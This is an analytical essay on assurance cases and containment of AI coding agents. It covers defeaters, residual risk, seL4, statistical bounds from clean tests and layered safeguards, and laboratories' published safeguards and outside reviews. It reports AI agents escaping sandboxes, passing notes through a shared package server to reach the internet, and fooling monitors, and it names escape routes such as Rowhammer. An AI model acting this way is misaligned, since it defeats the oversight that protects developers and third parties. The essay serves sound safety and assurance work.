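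Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking assurance cases, includes a search for defeaters. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, one whose authors have searched thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. The method also includes a way to calculate numerical confidence, but Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI.

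Under their rules, a claim counts as unsupported as soon as somebody attaches a defeater to it, even if nobody has investigated the doubt yet. Every claim that depends on it also becomes unsupported, up to the top-level claim. These claims may still be true, because a system can have a property that its owners have failed to demonstrate. For example, if the package server turns out to have a flaw, the company can no longer claim that the agent is unable to escape, even though it may be.

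A company can also commission a countercase, in which a different team argues that the agent can escape. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this team needs only one strong defeater, just as an attacker needs only one weakness. A countercase seems particularly suitable for containment, because a different team may think of escape routes that the sandbox's builders missed.

One obvious defeater for the example comes from OpenAI's July incident:

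> Defeater to 4.2: agents elsewhere used a shared package server to leave each other notes and reach the internet. This server may allow the same.

Suppose the company investigates and finds that its server accepts uploads and fetches missing packages from the internet. The defeater is then correct, and the company has to change the system rather than just reword the argument. It cuts the server's internet connection, has staff load the approved packages, and gives each task a fresh, read-only copy of them that it deletes afterwards. It then repeats the reachability analysis and tests whether anything the agent sends survives into the next task. If the results are good, the company has answered the defeater. It keeps the defeater and the response in the case so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see how it was resolved.

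Another defeater is much harder to answer:

> Defeater to 2.3: through Rowhammer errors, the agent might alter the kernel's record of capabilities and gain control of the network card.

The stress tests don't refute this, because they show only that certain patterns of use caused no errors in these chips, and a capable agent might try others. The company can't get a proof about a commercial memory chip either, so it has to decide whether it can accept the remaining doubt.

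### Residual risk and who accepts it

Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, a finished case may contain a defeater that nobody has refuted only if its owners have examined the doubt and recorded it as a residual risk. They have to consider how likely it is that they have misjudged the doubt and how bad the worst result would be. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the answers into four levels:

- A significant risk is above the threshold for concern on its own, so it can't remain in the case. The owners have to remove or reduce it.
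- A minor risk is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it.
- Minor risks are manageable if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
- Negligible risks stay below it even when there are many of the same kind.

In the example, the memory risk starts out as significant. If the agent took control of the network card, the only thing between it and the internet might be rules on the same server. The company therefore moves the network filter and the relay's account check to a separate machine. A memory error could still break the top claim by giving the agent the whole server, but the agent would then face another barrier. The entry in the case might read:

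> The residual risk is that memory errors could let the agent take control of the server. Stress tests found no errors, and a filter on separate hardware would still block other connections. The risk is rated minor, and the head of security accepts it for six months, for this server and this model. The assessment must be reopened if the memory chips, the filter or the model change, if the server records a memory error during a task, or if researchers publish a new attack on this type of memory.

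In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use "sentencing statement" for the document that justifies the decision to deploy. Its author needs the authority to refuse deployment. The team that built the sandbox shouldn't write it, since Bloomfield and Rushby make developers responsible for producing a safe system with a true case, and assessors responsible for accepting or rejecting it. Even with a separate author, the company is accepting a risk that may fall on somebody else, which is a reason to want an outside assessor. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in whether OpenAI's package server was good enough.

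A case also goes out of date. A new model, kernel version, chip or network rule should reopen the branch of the case that depends on it, and so should a relevant incident at another company. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 is little help here, because the series doesn't cover assurance for a service in continuing operation, according to the final draft of its first part (ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*, 2025). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* does provide for developing a case through a system's life and for attaching caveats and later removing them.

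Evidence from inside the company matters most. In an assurance case, the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June would have been rebutting defeaters, and the containment claim would have been unsupported from the first sign until somebody fixed the package server. An assurance case helps in this way only if the company stops its tests when the case fails.

### seL4 in military aircraft

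seL4 already has a place in real assurance cases. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a programme called HACMS to protect drones and other vehicles from hackers. Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014), in *Resolute*, describe a tool that the programme used to build assurance cases automatically. Engineers supply a model of the aircraft's design and rules for what counts as support for each claim. The drone's full flight software had a design model of over 7,000 lines and more than 50,000 lines of C code.

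In a simplified version of the drone, one claim was that the motor controller receives messages only from the ground station. The argument was that only the ground station can send messages that pass a decryption component, and that the controller receives only messages that have passed it. The tool started at the controller and traced each connection back to its source, checking that nothing along the way could alter the data. The claim held for one design but failed for another, in which a safety controller could bypass decryption and send messages directly. Gacek and colleagues used the same claims and rules for both designs, so the tool found the problem from the design alone. The same approach would suit the company's gateway, with the claim that every message leaving the server has passed the filter.

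seL4 entered the argument through a very short rule:

> A process's memory is protected if the design model lists its operating system as "seL4".

The rule is convenient but far too permissive for a containment case. An ordinary x86 server running seL4 would satisfy it, although seL4 has no integrity proof for that hardware. Gacek and colleagues acknowledge that their example rules don't fully describe memory protection. They also note that the tool had no specific place to record context or assumptions, which are the source of most of the doubt about a verified kernel.

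The HACMS programme tested its aircraft as well as making assurance arguments about them. In February 2017, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter flew a mission while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the helicopter's safe operation. This is good evidence that isolation between components worked against those attacks, but much weaker evidence that it would work against others. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) also credits seL4 with preventing an exploit in one piece of software from affecting another, but describes a later type of attack that threatens the HACMS approach.

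In the design process of CASE, a later DARPA programme, engineers work out the security requirements, change the design to meet them, verify it, generate the code that joins the parts, and finally document the evidence in an assurance case (Cofer, *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*, 2022). *Cyber Resilient Architectural Patterns* (Collins Aerospace, 2019) says proofs are needed because security requirements are often "shall not" statements, which no test can establish. Containment claims have the same form. Cofer's *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* describes a gateway built through this process for a military helicopter. It runs on seL4, monitors messages between wireless devices and the aircraft's existing networks, and checks that any device trying to join is running trustworthy software. The company's gateway would do a similar job, but its untrusted device is an agent that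 may be looking for a way through.

### Whether assurance cases work

An aircraft with a safety case can still be unsafe. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, told the "Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference that the outsourced safety case had produced a great deal of paper declaring the aircraft safe but had missed obvious risks. In the Nimrod Review (2009), quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Haddon-Cave called the case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and wrote that safety cases should be "about managing risk, not assuming safety".

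A central argument of *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), by MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is that safety cases in general are prone to confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research finding that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce.

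*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replies that Leveson gives too much space to Nimrod and doesn't show that safety cases fail, and that published data from places such as the North Sea oil industry don't support her criticism. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer on a safety mailing list sees no systematic bias either, and knows companies that present the same arguments for the same equipment under safety-case rules and in civil aviation, which certifies aircraft differently. This suggests that the bias, where it exists, isn't unique to safety cases. But an AI laboratory still has the problem, because it usually wants to run its test and also writes the argument that the test is safe.

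Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept this criticism and answer it with defeaters and countercases. These should help, but a team can treat them as a formality, just as it can the argument itself. If a company lists twenty trivial defeaters and leaves out the package server, its assurance case is longer but has the same fault as the Nimrod case.

Researchers also disagree about whether computers should check the argument itself. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that translating a case into formal logic would improve it enough to be worthwhile, and warns that fewer people would be able to read it. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) see more promise in machine-checked cases, because existing cases can contain logical fallacies and lack evidence, but they agree that cases are mainly for human readers. Graydon's worry seems more serious for the coding agent. A checker could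 usefully confirm that every branch ends in evidence, but it couldn't judge whether a review of the package server was any good. The network engineer who could judge that may not read formal logic.

There is little evidence that assurance cases make systems safer. Sujan and colleagues report that studies have found a lack of evidence that they work as a tool for regulators, and Habli and colleagues also find the evidence thin. Better evidence would be hard to get, since serious accidents are rare and industries that require safety cases usually have many other rules. Containment failures are easier to study, because laboratories run hundreds of thousands of tests and could compare the tests that had a written case with those that didn't.

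## How much confidence clean tests and layered safeguards give

When the company's head of security accepts a residual risk as "minor", they are relying on a rough probability estimate. Statisticians and safety engineers have worked out how far tests, proofs and extra safeguards can support such an estimate.

### What a thousand clean runs show

Suppose the company runs its coding agent 1,000 times and records no escapes. If every run has the same chance s of an escape, and no run affects another, the chance of n clean runs in a row is:

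> (1 − s)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of s at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − s)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for large n:

> s ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the escape rate is 0.3%. At that rate, 141,006 runs, the number Anthropic first reviewed, would include about 423 escapes. The company would need about 423,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one expected escape in 141,006 runs.

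The true rate may be far below the bound, in which case a short series of tests will probably miss the problem. Anthropic found about one bad run in 23,500. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 runs has a 96% chance of containing no bad runs.

Even this bound holds only if the runs are independent, and they often aren't. Four of Anthropic's six bad runs came from the same test scenario, and all six resulted from the same configuration mistake. Suppose the company's 1,000 runs consist of ten scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the agent either always escapes in a given scenario or never does. The company then has ten independent results instead of 1,000, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 26%.

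The bound also assumes that the escape rate stays the same. If agents can leave each other notes, as they did on OpenAI's package server, the rate may be zero until one agent finds a flaw and close to 100% afterwards. An agent that recognises a test might also behave well until the test is over.

Clean test results for one model are almost irrelevant to a stronger one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two new models beat the institute's hardest test network in every completed run, while an earlier model never did.

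Finally, an escape is counted only if somebody notices it. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) use the term "oracle" for whatever decides whether a test has passed, and cautiously assume that a faulty oracle passes every test. That assumption is plausible for containment, since Anthropic's bad runs went unnoticed for months. The company can check its own oracle during the drills in which staff open a forbidden connection.

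### Adding up the doubts

A proof has no sampling error, but its assumptions can be false. Let d₁ to dₙ be the chances that each of n assumptions is false. Then:

> Chance that at least one is false ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

If each of ten assumptions has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10%. It is 9.6% if the assumptions are independent, and 1% if they are either all true or all false. The company can use the 10% limit without knowing how the assumptions are related.

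The chance of an error in the proof adds almost nothing to this total. If there is a one in a million chance that the checker accepted a false proof, the total rises from 10% to 10.0001%, and a second proof checker could remove only the extra 0.0001 percentage points. Halving the doubt about a single assumption, perhaps by testing the network card, would lower the total by half a percentage point, which is 5,000 times as much.

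The proof still matters. Without it, the company would have to add its doubt about thousands of lines of kernel code, and that doubt might well exceed the other ten combined. The proof has made it tiny, so further effort should go elsewhere.

A proof also assumes that the specification is correct, so a program with a valid proof may still not be "perfect". In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) call a program perfect if it never fails in the ways that matter, however long it runs.

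The same arithmetic makes it hard to be confident in a whole assurance case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a small part of a safety case about misuse, the argument that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This part has seven components, and 95% confidence in it requires about 99.3% confidence in each. The containment case for the coding agent has 13 claims that rest directly on evidence, so the company would need about 99.6% confidence in each to reach the same 95%. A review of the package server seems unlikely to justify that much confidence.

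### Why two layers are weaker than they look

So far, one false assumption has been enough to invalidate the claim. Layered safeguards should help because the agent has to get through all of them. Two layers that each fail once in 1,000 attempts would fail together once in a million only if their failures were independent.

Experiments with separately written programs have shown that this is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some demands (situations in which a safeguard has to act) are harder than others, and that the hard ones tend to defeat both programs. Suppose that 1% of escape attempts are hard, and that each layer stops every easy attempt but misses 10% of the hard ones. Each layer then fails once in 1,000 attempts overall. But even if the two layers fail independently on the hard attempts, both fail together in:

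> 1% × 10% × 10% = 1 in 10,000

This is 100 times worse than one in a million. To calculate it, the company would have to know how the difficulty of attempts varies, and it almost certainly doesn't.

### One ordinary layer and one that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this problem for systems with one ordinary safeguard and one very simple one. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. One uses about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim they contain no faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

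Call the ordinary layer A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a randomly selected demand, and p_B the chance that B is imperfect, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The result is:

> Chance that both layers fail on a random demand ≤ p_A × p_B

If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that B fails whenever A does. The system can therefore fail on a given demand only if A fails on it and B is imperfect. Perfection is a fixed property of B as a whole, so once p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on one demand is no evidence about whether B is perfect, and p_A and p_B can be multiplied. The failure probabilities of two ordinary layers can't be multiplied in this way, because one layer's failure suggests that the demand is hard, so the other layer is more likely to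 fail too.

In the running example, everything that leaves the server passes through a verified filter in the gateway and then through an ordinary filter on a separate machine. Suppose the ordinary filter fails on 1 in 1,000 attempts. Suppose also that the verified filter depends on five assumptions with a 1% chance each of being false, so that the chance of its being imperfect is at most about 1 in 20. Then:

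> 1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000

The figure of 1 in 20 is cautious, since Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple and thoroughly checked layer. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended this approach to a second layer that is only "quasi-perfect".

### Faults that defeat both layers

Both filters might have the same mistake. For example, if the company's network design says that traffic to the package server is safe, both filters will let it through, and neither will help if the server then forwards it. Let C be the chance of such a shared fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume that the system is certain to fail if there is one, which gives:

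> Chance of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

If C is 1 in 1,000, the total is about 1 in 950, and the shared fault accounts for 95% of it. The table shows how much each improvement would help.

| Change | Failures per 100,000 random attempts, at most |
|---|---|
| None | 105 |
| The ordinary filter becomes ten times more reliable | 100.5 |
| The verified filter is certainly perfect | 100 |
| A shared fault becomes ten times less likely | 15 |

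The company would therefore gain much more from asking an outsider to review the network design than from improving either filter.

Littlewood and Rushby's own example uses a lower probability for the shared fault, 1 in 100,000, with failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 for the ordinary layer and 1 in 100 for the simple one. The total probability of failure is about 2 in 100,000, and the shared fault accounts for half of it. They took the 1 in 100,000 from guidance for Britain's civil nuclear plants, which recommends that nobody claim a lower probability for faults common to several layers, because assessors will always have some doubt about whether the requirements are right.

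They also describe a 2005 incident in which two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel although other tanks held plenty. Two computers could move fuel between the tanks, and the one that seemed healthier was in charge. It gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A third device monitored fuel levels independently, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed. All three safeguards depended on the same mistaken idea of what counted as a healthy computer. The company would make a similar mistake if its monitoring ignored strange network traffic whenever the gateway reported that it was working normally.

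A layer of safeguards also has to be switched on to work. Anthropic writes that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what Claude did in the 2026 incidents, but it had left them off for the tests.

### When the agent chooses the attempts

These models all assume that demands arise at random, not from an adversary. This is reasonable for a reactor, because faults such as burst pipes aren't chosen to make the shutdown software fail. A hostile agent, however, may search for the conditions under which its safeguards fail. If the ordinary filter misses 1 in 1,000 kinds of message, an agent that can find out which kind it misses will send only that kind.

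To allow for this, the company could assume that the agent always gets past the ordinary filter and set p_A to 1. The bound then becomes:

> 1/1,000 + 999/1,000 × 1 × 1/20 ≈ 1/20

The estimate has risen from about 1 in 950 to about 1 in 20. The shared fault now hardly matters, and the company should instead work on the assumptions behind the verified filter.

An ordinary layer's failure rate is an average over attempts, so an agent can get past it by choosing its attempts well or by making many of them. Even if the attempts are random, a layer that fails on 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts. If the verified filter is perfect, it stops every attempt. The 1 in 20 in this calculation is the company's estimate of the chance that the filter isn't perfect, and that chance doesn't rise when the agent tries harder.

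### When good news lowers confidence

Layers of evidence can share a flaw, just as layers of protection can. Littlewood and Wright studied arguments that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, supported by two "legs", one based on tests and the other on a proof. The tests depend on an oracle, which judges whether the system's output is correct, and the proof depends on a specification. Someone who misunderstands what the system should do may get both wrong.

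In one example, the assessor sees 4,602 clean tests. Someone who fully trusted the oracle and had no prior opinion about the failure rate would be 99% confident in the claim. The assessor thinks the oracle is as likely to be wrong as right, and so is only 88% confident. The proof alone also gives 88% confidence. Together, the tests and the proof give 95.5%, which cuts the doubt from 12% to 4.5%. Multiplying the two 12% doubts as if they were independent would have given only 1.4%.

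In another example, adding a successful proof as the second leg makes an assessor who already has clean tests less confident. The assessor starts out 80% confident. The proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone would raise it to 99.96%, but both together would raise it to only 96.7%.

This assessor believes few programs are perfect, and so expects only about 1 in 100 to pass verification against a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright also assume that every program passes if the specification is wrong. A successful proof is therefore over 100 times more likely with a wrong specification than with a correct one, and it raises the assessor's probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. In this example, when the specification is wrong, the test oracle is nearly always wrong too, so the clean tests also become much weaker evidence.

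Clean tests can also lower confidence on their own. In a third example, 17,921 clean tests lower it from 99.6% to 67%, because such a long clean record makes the assessor suspect that the test oracle is missing failures.

Littlewood and Wright picked some of these beliefs to produce surprising results, and they don't know whether real experts would hold them. But the same mechanism appears in the proof about tool calls, which succeeded because the agent made none. That success should have raised suspicion about the specification. To keep the two legs separate, the company could have one team write the proof's specification and another decide what counts as an escape in the tests.

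Littlewood and Wright prove that clean tests cannot lower confidence in a claim that a system never fails. A perfect system would always pass, so passing can only support the claim. A claim that an agent cannot escape containment is of this kind. Clean tests may still add very little confidence, since an almost perfect system would nearly always pass them too.

### The dispute over numbers

Some researchers want people who write assurance cases to state their confidence as a probability. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from "the inevitability of uncertainty". Nobody can be certain that a safety claim is true, and experts have to use their judgment, so they should express that judgment in a form others can examine.

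Numerical estimates can also help a developer decide which doubts to investigate first and when to stop. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* found that making such estimates can improve a safety case even when the estimates are poor.

An assessor who is unsure of the estimates themselves can also use a simple rule, which Littlewood and Rushby describe as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the ordinary layer fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the simple layer's chance of being imperfect is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor can then be 85% confident that the whole system fails less than once in 100 million random demands. This calculation is clear and easy to check, but it leaves 15% doubt, with no estimate of how often the system would fail if either claim were wrong.

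One argument against relying on such numbers is that they depend heavily on the method used to calculate them. *Assessing confidence* put the same made-up inputs, mostly between 60% and 90%, into two standard methods. Multiplying the probabilities gave 20% confidence in the claim, while adding the doubts gave 0%. The two methods agree closely only when every input is near 100%.

Adding up doubts can also make a more careful analysis look less certain. If the company splits one vague assumption with a 1% doubt into five precise ones with a 1% doubt each, the total doubt rises from 1% to as much as 5%, even though the company now understands the system better. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to correct for this by hand, but the correction is another subjective judgment.

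For containment, the most serious objection is that some inputs are close to guesses. Nobody has a record of how often a new model finds an unknown flaw in a particular package server. *Assessing confidence* proposes having several language models act as an expert panel to estimate such probabilities. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but a panel of similar models could make the same mistake every time.

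The critics seem right about the overall figure. A company that announced a 97% probability of containment would be claiming more precision than it has, and the public might reasonably ask about the other 3%. The numbers are more useful for comparing doubts within one case. Suppose the company puts its doubt about the package server at 3% and its doubt about the kernel build at 0.1%. Even if both figures were wrong by a factor of five, engineers should still start with the package server.

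## What laboratories publish about containment and who checks it

Outsiders who want to estimate these doubts depend heavily on what the laboratories publish. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both described new safeguards in some detail, but outsiders still cannot verify most of what they published.

### New rules for tests

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then let them resume under new rules. It has asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to these rules, and reports that it also follows them.

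By default, a hacking test should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. Its only external connection should be to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. Testers should verify this setup before every evaluation. The company in the running example would need an exception, because its agent can also reach a package server.

Before the tests begin, the model should look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. It should do this without internet access and under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers should also confirm that every task has a solution. This matters for containment because agents that can't finish a task often look for a way around it, as OpenAI's agents did with problems that no model had ever solved.

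The prompt should state which targets and actions the test permits. Anthropic wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies. A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model goes out of scope.

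AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes a similar move towards several layers of containment. High-risk or untrusted code from its models must run in virtual machines. Two separate sets of controls restrict network access, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster around it. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from loosening its own limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can reach. This last change addresses the July failure most directly, because the agents got out through one of these services.

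OpenAI lists all this under the heading "Changes made", but much of it was unfinished, including its tools for regular automated testing and for halting evaluations across the company. Less than four weeks later, an agent got out through an address lookup service and the automatic shutdown failed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards.

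### Promises, descriptions and test results

These statements differ in how much they can support a containment claim. Some are commitments about what a laboratory or its partners will do. Others describe what a laboratory has already set up or report the results of its tests.

| Statement | Kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: testers verify the sandbox before every evaluation | Commitment | Whether anyone else sees the results |
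| Anthropic: its computing clusters block outbound traffic by default | Description | Which exceptions exist |
| Anthropic: a scan of recent internal tests found no agent breaking through its sandbox software | Test result | Tests that ran outside that software |
| Anthropic: new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents | Test result | Behaviour that nobody has seen yet |
| OpenAI: high-risk code runs only in virtual machines | Description | Which hypervisor, with which settings |
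| OpenAI: two independent layers restrict the network | Description | Whether both trust the same service |
| OpenAI: staff will be able to halt evaluations across the company | Commitment | When the tool will be ready |
| OpenAI: its current monitoring would have alerted staff over a day before the Hugging Face breach | Test result at best | How OpenAI worked this out |

None of these statements is a proof. Both companies now rely on virtual machines, but neither names the hypervisor in its account, so a reader can't tell whether any published hypervisor proofs apply.

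The test results are the most informative, partly because some of them are unfavourable. The scan in the table also found sandbox misconfigurations that Anthropic's models had used. None led to a compromise outside the sandbox, but the kind of mistake behind the earlier incidents was clearly still occurring.

Anthropic also ran several monitors on the transcripts of its incidents. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated, which reads transcripts after a run ends, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the run with the malicious package. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The same bad argument defeated both Mythos 5's judgment and the monitor, so the two did not work as separate layers of protection.

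Another monitor, built into Anthropic's coding product, blocks dangerous actions before they run. It would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% by an older model, Opus 4.7, but only 7% by an internal research model. Anthropic suggests the research model's attack looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which the monitor had instructions not to block.

OpenAI's claim about its own monitoring warrants some caution, because in June its staff received an alert and still let the test continue. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That rule would probably have made more difference in June than a better monitor.

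Nearly all of this published material concerns the sandbox where commands run. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the main public document on the other boundary, which surrounds the model's own server. In an earlier version, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security, mostly to learn how much such security would slow its work. It had not focused on corresponding physical security, but it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

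### Safety cases for frontier AI

These statements would be easier to judge if a laboratory joined them into one argument, called a safety case. In 2024, researchers began working out how to write safety cases for advanced AI. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument: that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it wouldn't try, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Containment belongs mainly to the second kind. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, proposes that companies use safety cases in their own decisions and governments use them in regulation.

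Laboratories have since published long arguments of this sort. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a pilot report for Anthropic about the risk that its models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a longer argument about newer models, built on eight main claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that other safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe if a model turns out to be misaligned, meaning it acts against its developer's intentions.

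According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic used its August report to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Assurance cases should respond this way to a defeater, which is evidence that undermines their claims. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found some of the new information alarming but was moderately reassured overall, assuming Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

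Sandboxes play only a small part in these reports. In the August report, the section on sandboxing in training and evaluations is in an appendix, where it starts on page 82 and ends by page 83. Anthropic's April report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview has less than a page on the subject.

The reports also set out to support a different claim, that catastrophic risk is low. This could be true even if an agent broke out of its sandbox and hacked a company. It is a reasonable claim for a laboratory to address, since a catastrophe would be far worse than a stolen database, but it gives no assurance to the next company in Hugging Face's position. A case for containment would have to name the agent, the configuration and the boundary, as the coding agent's case does, and trace every branch of the argument to its evidence. No published case appears to do this for a laboratory's own sandboxes.

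One obstacle to publishing a full case is that it would describe the defences to attackers. Anthropic withholds text that would increase the risk of misuse or that is commercially sensitive. seL4's list of assumptions shows that developers can publish this kind of information and benefit from it, but seL4 is open source, so anybody can study it anyway. A laboratory could instead show the full case to outside reviewers and publish only the argument and their verdict.

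### What outside reviewers can see

Most of the published reviews come from METR, whose access has varied widely. For the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) confirms that METR saw the redacted and unredacted versions.

The following August's report got a lighter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, so they could check whether its arguments made sense but not whether the sandboxes were configured as described. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say the process changed none of their conclusions.

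METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerns an earlier report from February 2026, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about AI systems automating research. That conclusion did not concern containment. Still, a company's right to veto a review is a problem even if the company never uses it, because readers can't know whether the company has blocked a review.

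The terms for outside evaluators have since improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The scope matters a lot for containment because an assessor who studies only how a model behaves may never look at the package server.

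This kind of access lets a reviewer test a safeguard instead of reading about it. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing a hostile AI model trying to defeat the software that monitors agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors could not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have revealed the plan almost immediately, and METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. This test is much better evidence than a description of the monitors. Nobody seems to have published a comparable outside test of a laboratory's sandboxes.

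Reviewers also need time. In their six days at OpenAI, METR's investigators had 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to review. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the investigators used AI agents to read this material, including one that had taken part in the hack. They don't believe it deceived them, but they can't confirm that. Anthropic's more generous agreement with METR about its own incidents runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and allows employees to share confidential information.

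An auditor with good access may still lack independence. Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, two places above formal verification. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits and also ran the misconfigured tests in which Anthropic's models reached the internet. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations, and independent reviewers examined it for bias. Auditing may well deserve its rank, but an auditor that also builds test environments should not be the only one checking them.

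A letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, lists questions that, in the office's view, the company had left partly unanswered. They include what period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 reviewed runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that its three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days.

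The law defines such incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts, but only outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody in July, so a developer could plausibly argue that it didn't have to report a similar escape.

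The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it. The Code also lists sandboxes, such as virtual machines, among the measures against a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company.

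OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit both sets of rules. It notes that OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the amount of computing power that triggers legal duties. A statement that OpenAI meets its legal duties may therefore cover different models and harms from a statement that it meets its own standards.

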